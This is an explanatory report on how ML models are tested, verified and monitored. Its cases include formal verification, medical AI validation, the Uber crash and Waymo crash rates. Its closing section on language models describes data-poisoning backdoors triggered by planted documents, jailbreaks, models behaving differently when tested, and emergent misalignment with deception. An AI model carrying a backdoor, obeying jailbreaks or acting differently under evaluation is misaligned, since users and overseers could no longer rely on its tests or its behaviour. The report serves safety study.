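Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. At worst, a change of size r lowers the probability of the class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). If r is smaller than R, this probability stays above ½ and the class remains the most frequent one.

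Suppose σ is 0.25, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and the model recognises a stop sign in 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9866. Φ⁻¹(0.9866) is about 2.21, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.21 ≈ 0.55. Even if the model recognised the sign in every copy, the radius would be only 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000.

A Euclidean radius of 0.55 permits only a small change to an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet picture, each value can change by 0.0014, about a third of one brightness step, so even the faintest visible haze would exceed the radius.

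The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, which has to classify thousands of copies of each image. That is too slow for a car that gets ten images a second, unless the model uses far fewer copies, which reduces the radius it can certify. More noise increases the possible radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

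### Proof by calculating bounds

Formal verification leaves no statistical uncertainty. Its simplest form, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take.

Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, 3x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x). Its output is h₁ − h₂, and a positive output means "stop sign". If the original input is x = 1 and may change by up to ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, h₁ between 2.7 and 3.3, and h₂ between 1.8 and 2.2. The output is therefore at least 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5. This bound is positive, which proves that the network recognises the sign for every permitted input.

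With ε = 0.3, the method fails because h₁ lies between 2.1 and 3.9 and h₂ between 1.4 and 2.6, so the lower bound on the output is 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5. The true output is 3x − 2x = x, which is at least 0.7. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which occur at different inputs.

One remedy is to split the range. For x between 0.7 and 1, the output is at least 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1, and for x between 1 and 1.3 it is at least 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4. Together, these two bounds complete the proof. The other remedy is to write each bound as a formula in x, so that the verifier can correctly subtract h₂ = 2x from h₁ = 3x. The best current tools combine both. In a large network, however, each further round of splitting can double the number of cases, so the computing time can grow exponentially.

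### Collision avoidance and the size limits

The classic success of formal verification is its use on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers can state requirements directly in terms of these inputs, such as that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. This requirement covers a whole region of flight situations rather than a small ball around one recorded case.

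In 2017, when researchers first verified these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now solve all 186 combinations of network and requirement with a limit of about two minutes each. The network meets the requirement in 139 cases and violates it in 47. For each violation, the tool returns a specific situation in which the requirement fails, so engineers can judge whether that situation is dangerous.

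Verification of image models has also progressed. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) already noted that the networks and requirements grew every year. The table below gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won overall.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
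| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The research teams that proposed the tasks left out easy cases in some of them, including those for the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, so these figures are not robust accuracies. They do show that network size alone is not what limits these checks. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the National Academies still listed networks of its kind as a challenge in 2025. But some of its 18 tasks change only a single pixel.

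The traffic sign results are the most worrying. The classifiers identify between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly, but no competitor could prove robustness in any of the 45 cases, and in 36 of them the winner found a small change to the image that causes a wrong answer. The test covered only nine images, each at five values of ε.

The National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use. That still seems fair, because the transformers in the competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

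### What a proof costs, and whether it is right

Developers can train a network so that proofs become easier, but this reduces its ordinary accuracy further. Ladner and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 network trained this way has a proven robust accuracy of 35.5% at ε = 8/255, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image, and an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. The best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.3% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%, but its robust accuracy is unproven and only means that four searches found no successful attack on that share of images.

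Undecided cases can also mislead a team that compares networks. At ε = 2/255, one network is provably robust on 66.0% of the images and another 6.6% are undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version of the network is provably robust on 60.3%, with 14.3% undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite its lower proven score.

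The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug, but even the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its creators wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

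There may be more wrong proofs than the competition detected, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so we cannot tell from the competition whether ACT was better or mistaken. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but treat this as a long-term goal.

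The network in the proof can also differ from the one in the car, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. When an output is extremely close to the limit, rounding can change whether it meets the requirement. Adding a safety margin to the requirement would cover most such cases.

### Neuron coverage

Because proofs are hard to obtain, some researchers looked for a way to tell whether a set of tests is thorough. They adapted a measure from programming, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute, to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image. Testers try to raise it by generating new images.

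The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak because a neural network has no separate instructions like lines of code. If no test runs a line of code, it may contain a bug that the tests could not have found, whereas a network's errors come from the combined values of many neurons. In the two-neuron example, the single input x = 1 activates both neurons and gives 100% coverage, but this shows nothing about other inputs.

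Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing search methods to reward higher coverage and compared the resulting test sets. Raising coverage led to fewer detected failures, less natural images, and wrong answers concentrated on fewer classes. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence in an assurance case, and a team that optimises for it may waste effort on unrealistic images.

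### Do small changes match real hazards?

The main objection to most of these checks is that the small input changes within an ε-ball have little to do with what goes wrong on a road. The National Academies accept such requirements as protection against malicious changes, but consider natural shifts, such as a change in the weather, more relevant to most uses. These shifts often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

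Haze shows how large the mismatch is. A simple formula for it is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εc

where c is the colour of the haze and ε now stands for its strength, from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing visible). At ε = 0.5, a black pixel in white haze becomes medium grey, a change of about 128 brightness steps. A ball of 8 steps around an image with black parts contains white haze only up to a strength of 0.03. It also contains countless patterns of coloured specks that no weather produces, so the model has to withstand irrelevant changes while the relevant one remains untested.

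*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness over meaningful features (haze, contrast and blur) instead of individual pixels. Engineers increase the strength of an effect on each image until the model makes an error. They can test a series of strengths, or use a formal verifier to cover every strength in between. They then compare how much haze different models or classes of traffic sign withstand, and look at the failing images to judge whether a person could still read the sign. The haze limit of 0.5 in Hawkins's traffic-sign example comes from this method.

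This form is easier to verify because only one number varies. A verifier can split the range from 0 to 0.5 into 100 pieces and check each one, whereas splitting every pixel value's range in two would create 2^150,528 cases.

Engineers can also translate the strength into physical terms. A sign at distance d in fog with density β keeps a share e^(−βd) of its contrast, so the strength is ε = 1 − e^(−βd). A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of roughly 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, and roughly 90 metres for one 20 metres away. Because distant objects fade more than near ones, a proof that assumes uniform haze is most meaningful for a classifier whose input shows only the sign.

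For changes without a simple formula, the National Academies suggest using a generative model that has learned them from data. Engineers connect the generator to the network and verify the two as one. The 2026 competition included several such tasks. In one, the generator produces camera images of a vehicle at a given distance, and the network's estimate must stay close to that distance. The winner proved 8 of the 21 cases, found violations in 12 and left one undecided. Another task involves an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The requirement limits how far the controller may depart from a simpler approximation, and several tools proved 59 of 60 cases and found one violation.

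A robustness proof that relies on an image generator covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on photographs without snow, the proof does not cover snowy conditions. Engineers need real images to check whether the generator is realistic.

Meaningful features also have to vary over a meaningful range. Another task in the competition involves a realistic disturbance, in which a robot's camera moves or turns slightly. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

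## Do models that pass their tests work safely in use?

Some do, but a good result in the developer's own test is weak evidence that a model will work safely in use. Several medical models did well in such tests but performed much worse in other hospitals or did not suit the clinics that used them. Most of these models had not been externally validated, which means testing a finished model on data from a place, time or institution that supplied none of its development data. AI-supported breast screening in Sweden and Waymo's driverless taxis have had good results in actual use.

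### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, a large American supplier of software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. Epic's internal documentation gave it an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. (Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.)

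*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, at the hospital's alert threshold the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert for 18% of all patients. That works out at roughly 1,700 missed cases and 6,900 alerts, of which about 840 were correct.

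Part of the gap comes from the labels, since Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little use to patients, but did not call its analysis wrong. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this is leakage, like predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs.

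External validation exposed the problem, but only three years after the release. A single outside test might have missed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. If Epic had tested the model only at the hospital with 0.83, the result would have confirmed its own figures.

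### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which is trained on each hospital's past patients and uses clinical criteria for sepsis as its label. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting right after each system introduced it. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

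| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version of Epic's model had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. Epic changed the algorithm, the labels and the training data at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

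A hospital has to test the model locally even when the published results are good, because a threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to detect 60% of cases. If Michigan used 37 instead of 14, it would detect far fewer cases.

In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, and the model flagged 60% of those, or about 42% of all cases. The study did not measure the alerts' effect on deaths, so it is still unknown whether they save lives.

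According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise where an image comes from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

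The networks could identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, and that alone is enough for a good score. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and labels every Mount Sinai image pneumonia and every NIH image healthy. It detects about 91% of the pneumonia cases, since most of them are at Mount Sinai, and correctly clears about 80% of the healthy patients. Its AUC is the average of these two figures, about 0.86, but it would be useless within either hospital because it would give every image there the same label.

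This shortcut raises a model's score on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but testing on images from a third hospital can reveal it. Calculating a separate AUC for each hospital would also have helped, because knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. Outside results were significantly lower in only three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built the same fault into their data by taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but only about 0.70 on images from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left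 or right side of an X-ray.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that had passed their quality screening and judged that none had produced a model fit for clinical use. Some studies had used X-rays of small children as the healthy comparison group, so a network could succeed by telling children from adults. Others used public collections that contained some of the same images, so the same image could end up in both the training and test sets.

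Developers could have avoided these faults by keeping duplicates together when splitting the data, and by testing the model at a hospital that supplied both infected and uninfected patients of similar ages. Few developers seem to do this routinely even now. The review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* notes that developers validate medical AI mostly on data distributed like the training data.

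A model can score lower at a new hospital for reasons other than having used a shortcut. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, one network's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.19 lower on images from a hospital in Hainan than on a public data set from Guangzhou. The Hainan hospital also used laboratory tests to identify the type of pneumonia, so differences in labelling may explain part of the drop.

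### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A model can have accurate outputs and still fail in a clinic. Google developed a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system was built to reject photographs too poor to judge, and it rejected 21% of the first 1,838. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and a slow internet connection caused delays.

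The rejections kept the network from guessing, as a safety engineer would want. But patients whose photographs it rejected were told to see a specialist, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong, and some of them lived far from the hospital. A developer needs a separate limit on how often the system may refuse to answer, as with warnings from a stop-sign recogniser.

The application scope apparently did not cover the lighting in the clinics. A trial of a few days with a few hundred photographs would have been enough to notice this, because the rejection rate can be measured without labels. More retrospective testing on good photographs would not have helped.

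### A randomised trial of breast screening

The strongest evidence that a model works in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists examine each image. In the AI group, a model assigned each image to one or two radiologists based on its risk score, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more detected cancers.

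More detections do not prove that screening misses fewer dangerous cancers, because some small tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results in January 2026:

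| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it was at most 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The trial thus shows that the AI group did not do much worse, but it does not show that the group had fewer interval cancers.

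The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of it depends on the additional cancers found by screening, which detected roughly 340 in the AI group and 260 in the control group. If the number of interval cancers had been the same in both groups, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%. It will take longer to learn how many of the additional cancers would have become dangerous.

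MASAI tested the model and the radiologists together, on the kind of patients the screening programme is meant for. Randomisation made the two groups comparable. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society funded the trial. The result may not hold with different mammography machines or less experienced radiologists. Such trials are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the usual American approval route, 510(k), requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to an existing one.

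### Do validated devices have fewer recalls?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

For devices without reported clinical validation, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. It is tempting to conclude that validation prevents recalls, but something else may cause both the missing validation and the recall. Here is an invented example in which validation has no effect at all:

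| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners with AI, no reported validation | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Scanners with AI, validated | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Pure software, no reported validation | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Pure software, validated | 300 | 3 (1%) |

Scanners have more parts that can fail, and few of their makers report validating the AI. Overall, 47 of 650 devices without validation are recalled, compared with 8 of 350 with it. The odds ratio is 3.3, even though validation makes no difference among devices with hardware or among those without it. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device contains hardware.

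Recalls also depend on someone noticing the fault. Public companies made 53% of the devices but 99% of the recalled units, which may mean that their products are worse or that more people use them. Lee and colleagues relied on the FDA's public summaries, so a device with no reported test may still have been tested.

Still, a causal effect is plausible. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, so many of the faults were probably present from the start, and a clinical test might have found some. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* also found a higher recall risk when information on clinical studies was missing. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 30 of 43 recalled devices had no reported clinical study. These analyses cover many of the same devices and rely on the same kind of public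 records, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

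The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to avoid needless braking.

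This was a fault in the stated scope. People cross roads away from crosswalks, and a team that had listed where pedestrians can appear would very likely have included those places. A closed-track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle could then have exposed both the changing classifications and the delay, while a larger test set of pedestrians on crosswalks would have exposed neither.

Other protections were missing besides better requirements for the model. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, as she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed risk and supervised its drivers.

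### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo has the longest record of driving without a person at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles of this driving. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

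The human baseline came from police reports and mileage data for the areas where Waymo drives. At the time, Waymo had to report even light contact, while people leave many crashes unreported, so its researchers added an estimate of the missing human crashes. If people fail to report a third of injury crashes, this correction makes the human rate 1.5 times as high. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers had found an injury crash rate 80% lower than the human rate. Without the correction, it would then be about 70% lower.

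*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a valuable outside check on Waymo's safety, though it has not yet passed peer review. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and kept only those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. This meant they didn't have to estimate unreported human crashes. They kept 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

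The result depends on those judgements, since the researchers set aside 308 other Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of these, or 45%, should have been counted. Across all companies, police were involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers judged too minor. If 16% of Waymo's 308 were added to the count, its rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

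Other parts of the comparison are less certain:

- In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but this is based on two crashes.
- For crashes with cyclists, the rate was 19% higher, based on three crashes.
- The advantage in injury crashes, 81%, is partly due to empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt.
- Nobody died in a Waymo crash during the study period. At the human rate, one would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and there would be a 33% chance of none, so this says little.

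Waymo also drove on slower streets. Almost half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and the difference could not be corrected for with the mileage data. The company's latest figures cover 220 million miles up to March 2026. EVwire reports that Waymo claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 45 fewer than expected. That implies about 3 such crashes, compared with the 48 expected of human drivers.

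A crash rate does not measure every danger. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to Waymo cars that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

Waymo visibly followed one of the principles by limiting where its driverless cars operated. It kept them off freeways during the period of these studies and added cities gradually. But the crash rate reflects the whole system, including redundant sensors, conventional software and remote staff, so it cannot show how much careful training and testing of the models contributed.

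### Monitoring for drift

Even a good external validation covers only one model over one period. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set, which came from the same institution but extended almost a year further into the pandemic. The distribution of a hospital's data can therefore shift even if the hospital changes nothing.

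Monitoring can cover a model's inputs, such as the brightness of images or the age of patients, and its outputs, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert. Both are easy to check and need no labels, but neither directly shows whether the model is right. If a sepsis model starts to miss more cases but also raises more false alarms, the number of alerts may stay the same.

The error rate is the only direct measure, and problems take a long time to show up in it. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and its model should detect 60. The number detected varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5, so the hospital investigates only if it falls to 45 or lower. If the true detection rate drops to 50%, the chance of an alarm is only 18% each month. On average, the hospital would take more than five months to notice, and by then the model would have missed over 50 additional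 patients. The hospital would detect the change sooner if it added up the shortfall over several months. In breast screening, the wait is even longer because interval cancers can take up to two years to appear.

Using a model can also distort the labels needed to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small there. In other uses, an alert can cause the opposite error by prompting treatment that prevents the predicted event, so that a correct warning looks false.

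The current reporting system makes it hard to tell how safely models work on the road. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and their results, published in July 2026, run only to December 2024. They consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want the US government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, so that a rising crash rate becomes visible quickly.

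### Testing again after retraining

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually retrain the model on newer data. This produces a different model, which can have new faults even if it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose the old version of a sign detector misses 100 of 10,000 signs and the new one misses 80. If the old version detected 50 of those 80, retraining has corrected 70 errors and introduced 50. Even the overall improvement could be due to chance, because if two equally good versions disagreed on 120 signs, their numbers of misses would differ by 20 or more about 8% of the time. And if most of the 50 new misses are at night, the new version is more dangerous for night driving.

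Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same fresh test data, examine the cases where their outputs differ, and repeat the separate tests for each important condition. They also have to set the alert threshold again, because the same score may mean a different risk in the new version.

A useful last step is to run the new version silently beside the old one, recording its outputs without acting on them. The hospitals in the sepsis study instead used the new version and ran the old one silently. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both silently, but the hospitals needed alerts in the meantime. In a car, a silent test can show where the new version would have braked, but not how other drivers would have reacted.

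### Which cases become public

Published cases are a poor guide to how often models fail, because people are more likely to write about a model that kills someone or misses two thirds of sepsis patients than about one that works as expected. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models in use are dangerous, and publications cover half of the dangerous models but only 1% of the others. Then 25 of the roughly 35 published cases, or more than 70%, involve dangerous models, compared with 5% of all models in use.

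The available evidence is also biased towards successes. Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this limits the whole line of research. Its former competitor Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for Teoh and colleagues to count. Without mileage data, nobody outside the company can say whether its crash rate was worse than that of human drivers. Undetected failures add to this bias, since a hospital that never checks its sepsis model will not report that it works badly.

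The two effects may not cancel out, and their sizes are unknown. The individual cases are still good evidence that a particular fault can occur and that a particular test can expose it. Sources in which the outcome does not determine what becomes public are better evidence of how often models fail. MASAI is one, because the researchers registered the trial and defined its main measure in the protocol. The recall study is another, because it started from all cleared devices, but it can count only the faults that someone noticed.

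## Do the principles carry over to general-purpose language models?

The principles also help with general-purpose language models, but they support weaker claims. A model of this kind, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Its developers then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. They can control the data, keep test data out of training and train against known kinds of failure, much as the makers of a stop-sign recogniser do. But nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask, so a good test result cannot be used to estimate how often the model will fail in use. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a test can do damage if the model can take actions. These two problems hardly arise in image recognition.

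### No fixed scope and no single right answer

To calculate a failure rate, developers need to know how often each input occurs and which outputs are wrong. Both are hard to determine for a language model. People use the same model for poems, tax questions and computer programs, and keep finding new uses, so the mix of inputs is unknown and changes. A developer can ban certain uses but can't physically keep other inputs out the way a factory can. Wrong outputs are hard to identify because, for example, a question about a persistent headache has many acceptable answers, and doctors may disagree about whether a particular answer is dangerous.

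Developers therefore mostly test for specific failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A simple rule can score some of these tests. For open-ended answers, a second language model often does the grading, and its errors limit what the test can show.

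Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 0.2% of cases, and the grader misses a fifth of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless answers. The measured failure rate is about 1.2%, almost six times the true rate. People can check the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they will not see the failures the grader missed.

### Removing dangerous text before training

A gap in the training data is normally a fault, but developers of language models sometimes want one. If a model has never read about biological weapons, it should be less able to help someone build them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with a filter that works in two steps:

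1. A program searches every document for terms on a list of suspicious words. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data, which was the case for more than 90%.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed everything the word list had caught. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about hazardous biology, and their other abilities did not measurably suffer.

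The gap was also hard to close. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model with a search engine can recover some of what the filter removed. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous information, helped prevent this. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put dangerous information in the prompt.

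The researchers measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which is only a rough stand-in for the ability to cause harm. The original test also had a shortcut: always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% correct. They therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Filtering training data is also better suited to removing knowledge than behaviour, since it is hard to imagine a word list that would remove deception.

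### A few hundred documents can plant a fault

Much of the training text comes from the public internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier research assumed the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount for a large model.

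Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

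As with the mislabelled snowy stop signs, a tiny share of the data can do serious harm, because the planted documents all push the model in the same direction. Checking a random sample of the data is unlikely to find them. If the documents in the largest training set average 1,000 tokens, about one in a million is poisoned, so a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. Ordinary tests do not help either, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

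Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the largest ones. But the number of documents was also decisive in a fine-tuning experiment where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, which these experiments did not test.

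### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning data can cause faults in subjects it doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training language models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make them misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid who did not take part in the study, says the misbehaviour included extreme responses, malicious recommendations and deception, and that the effect was surprisingly broad only in some cases.

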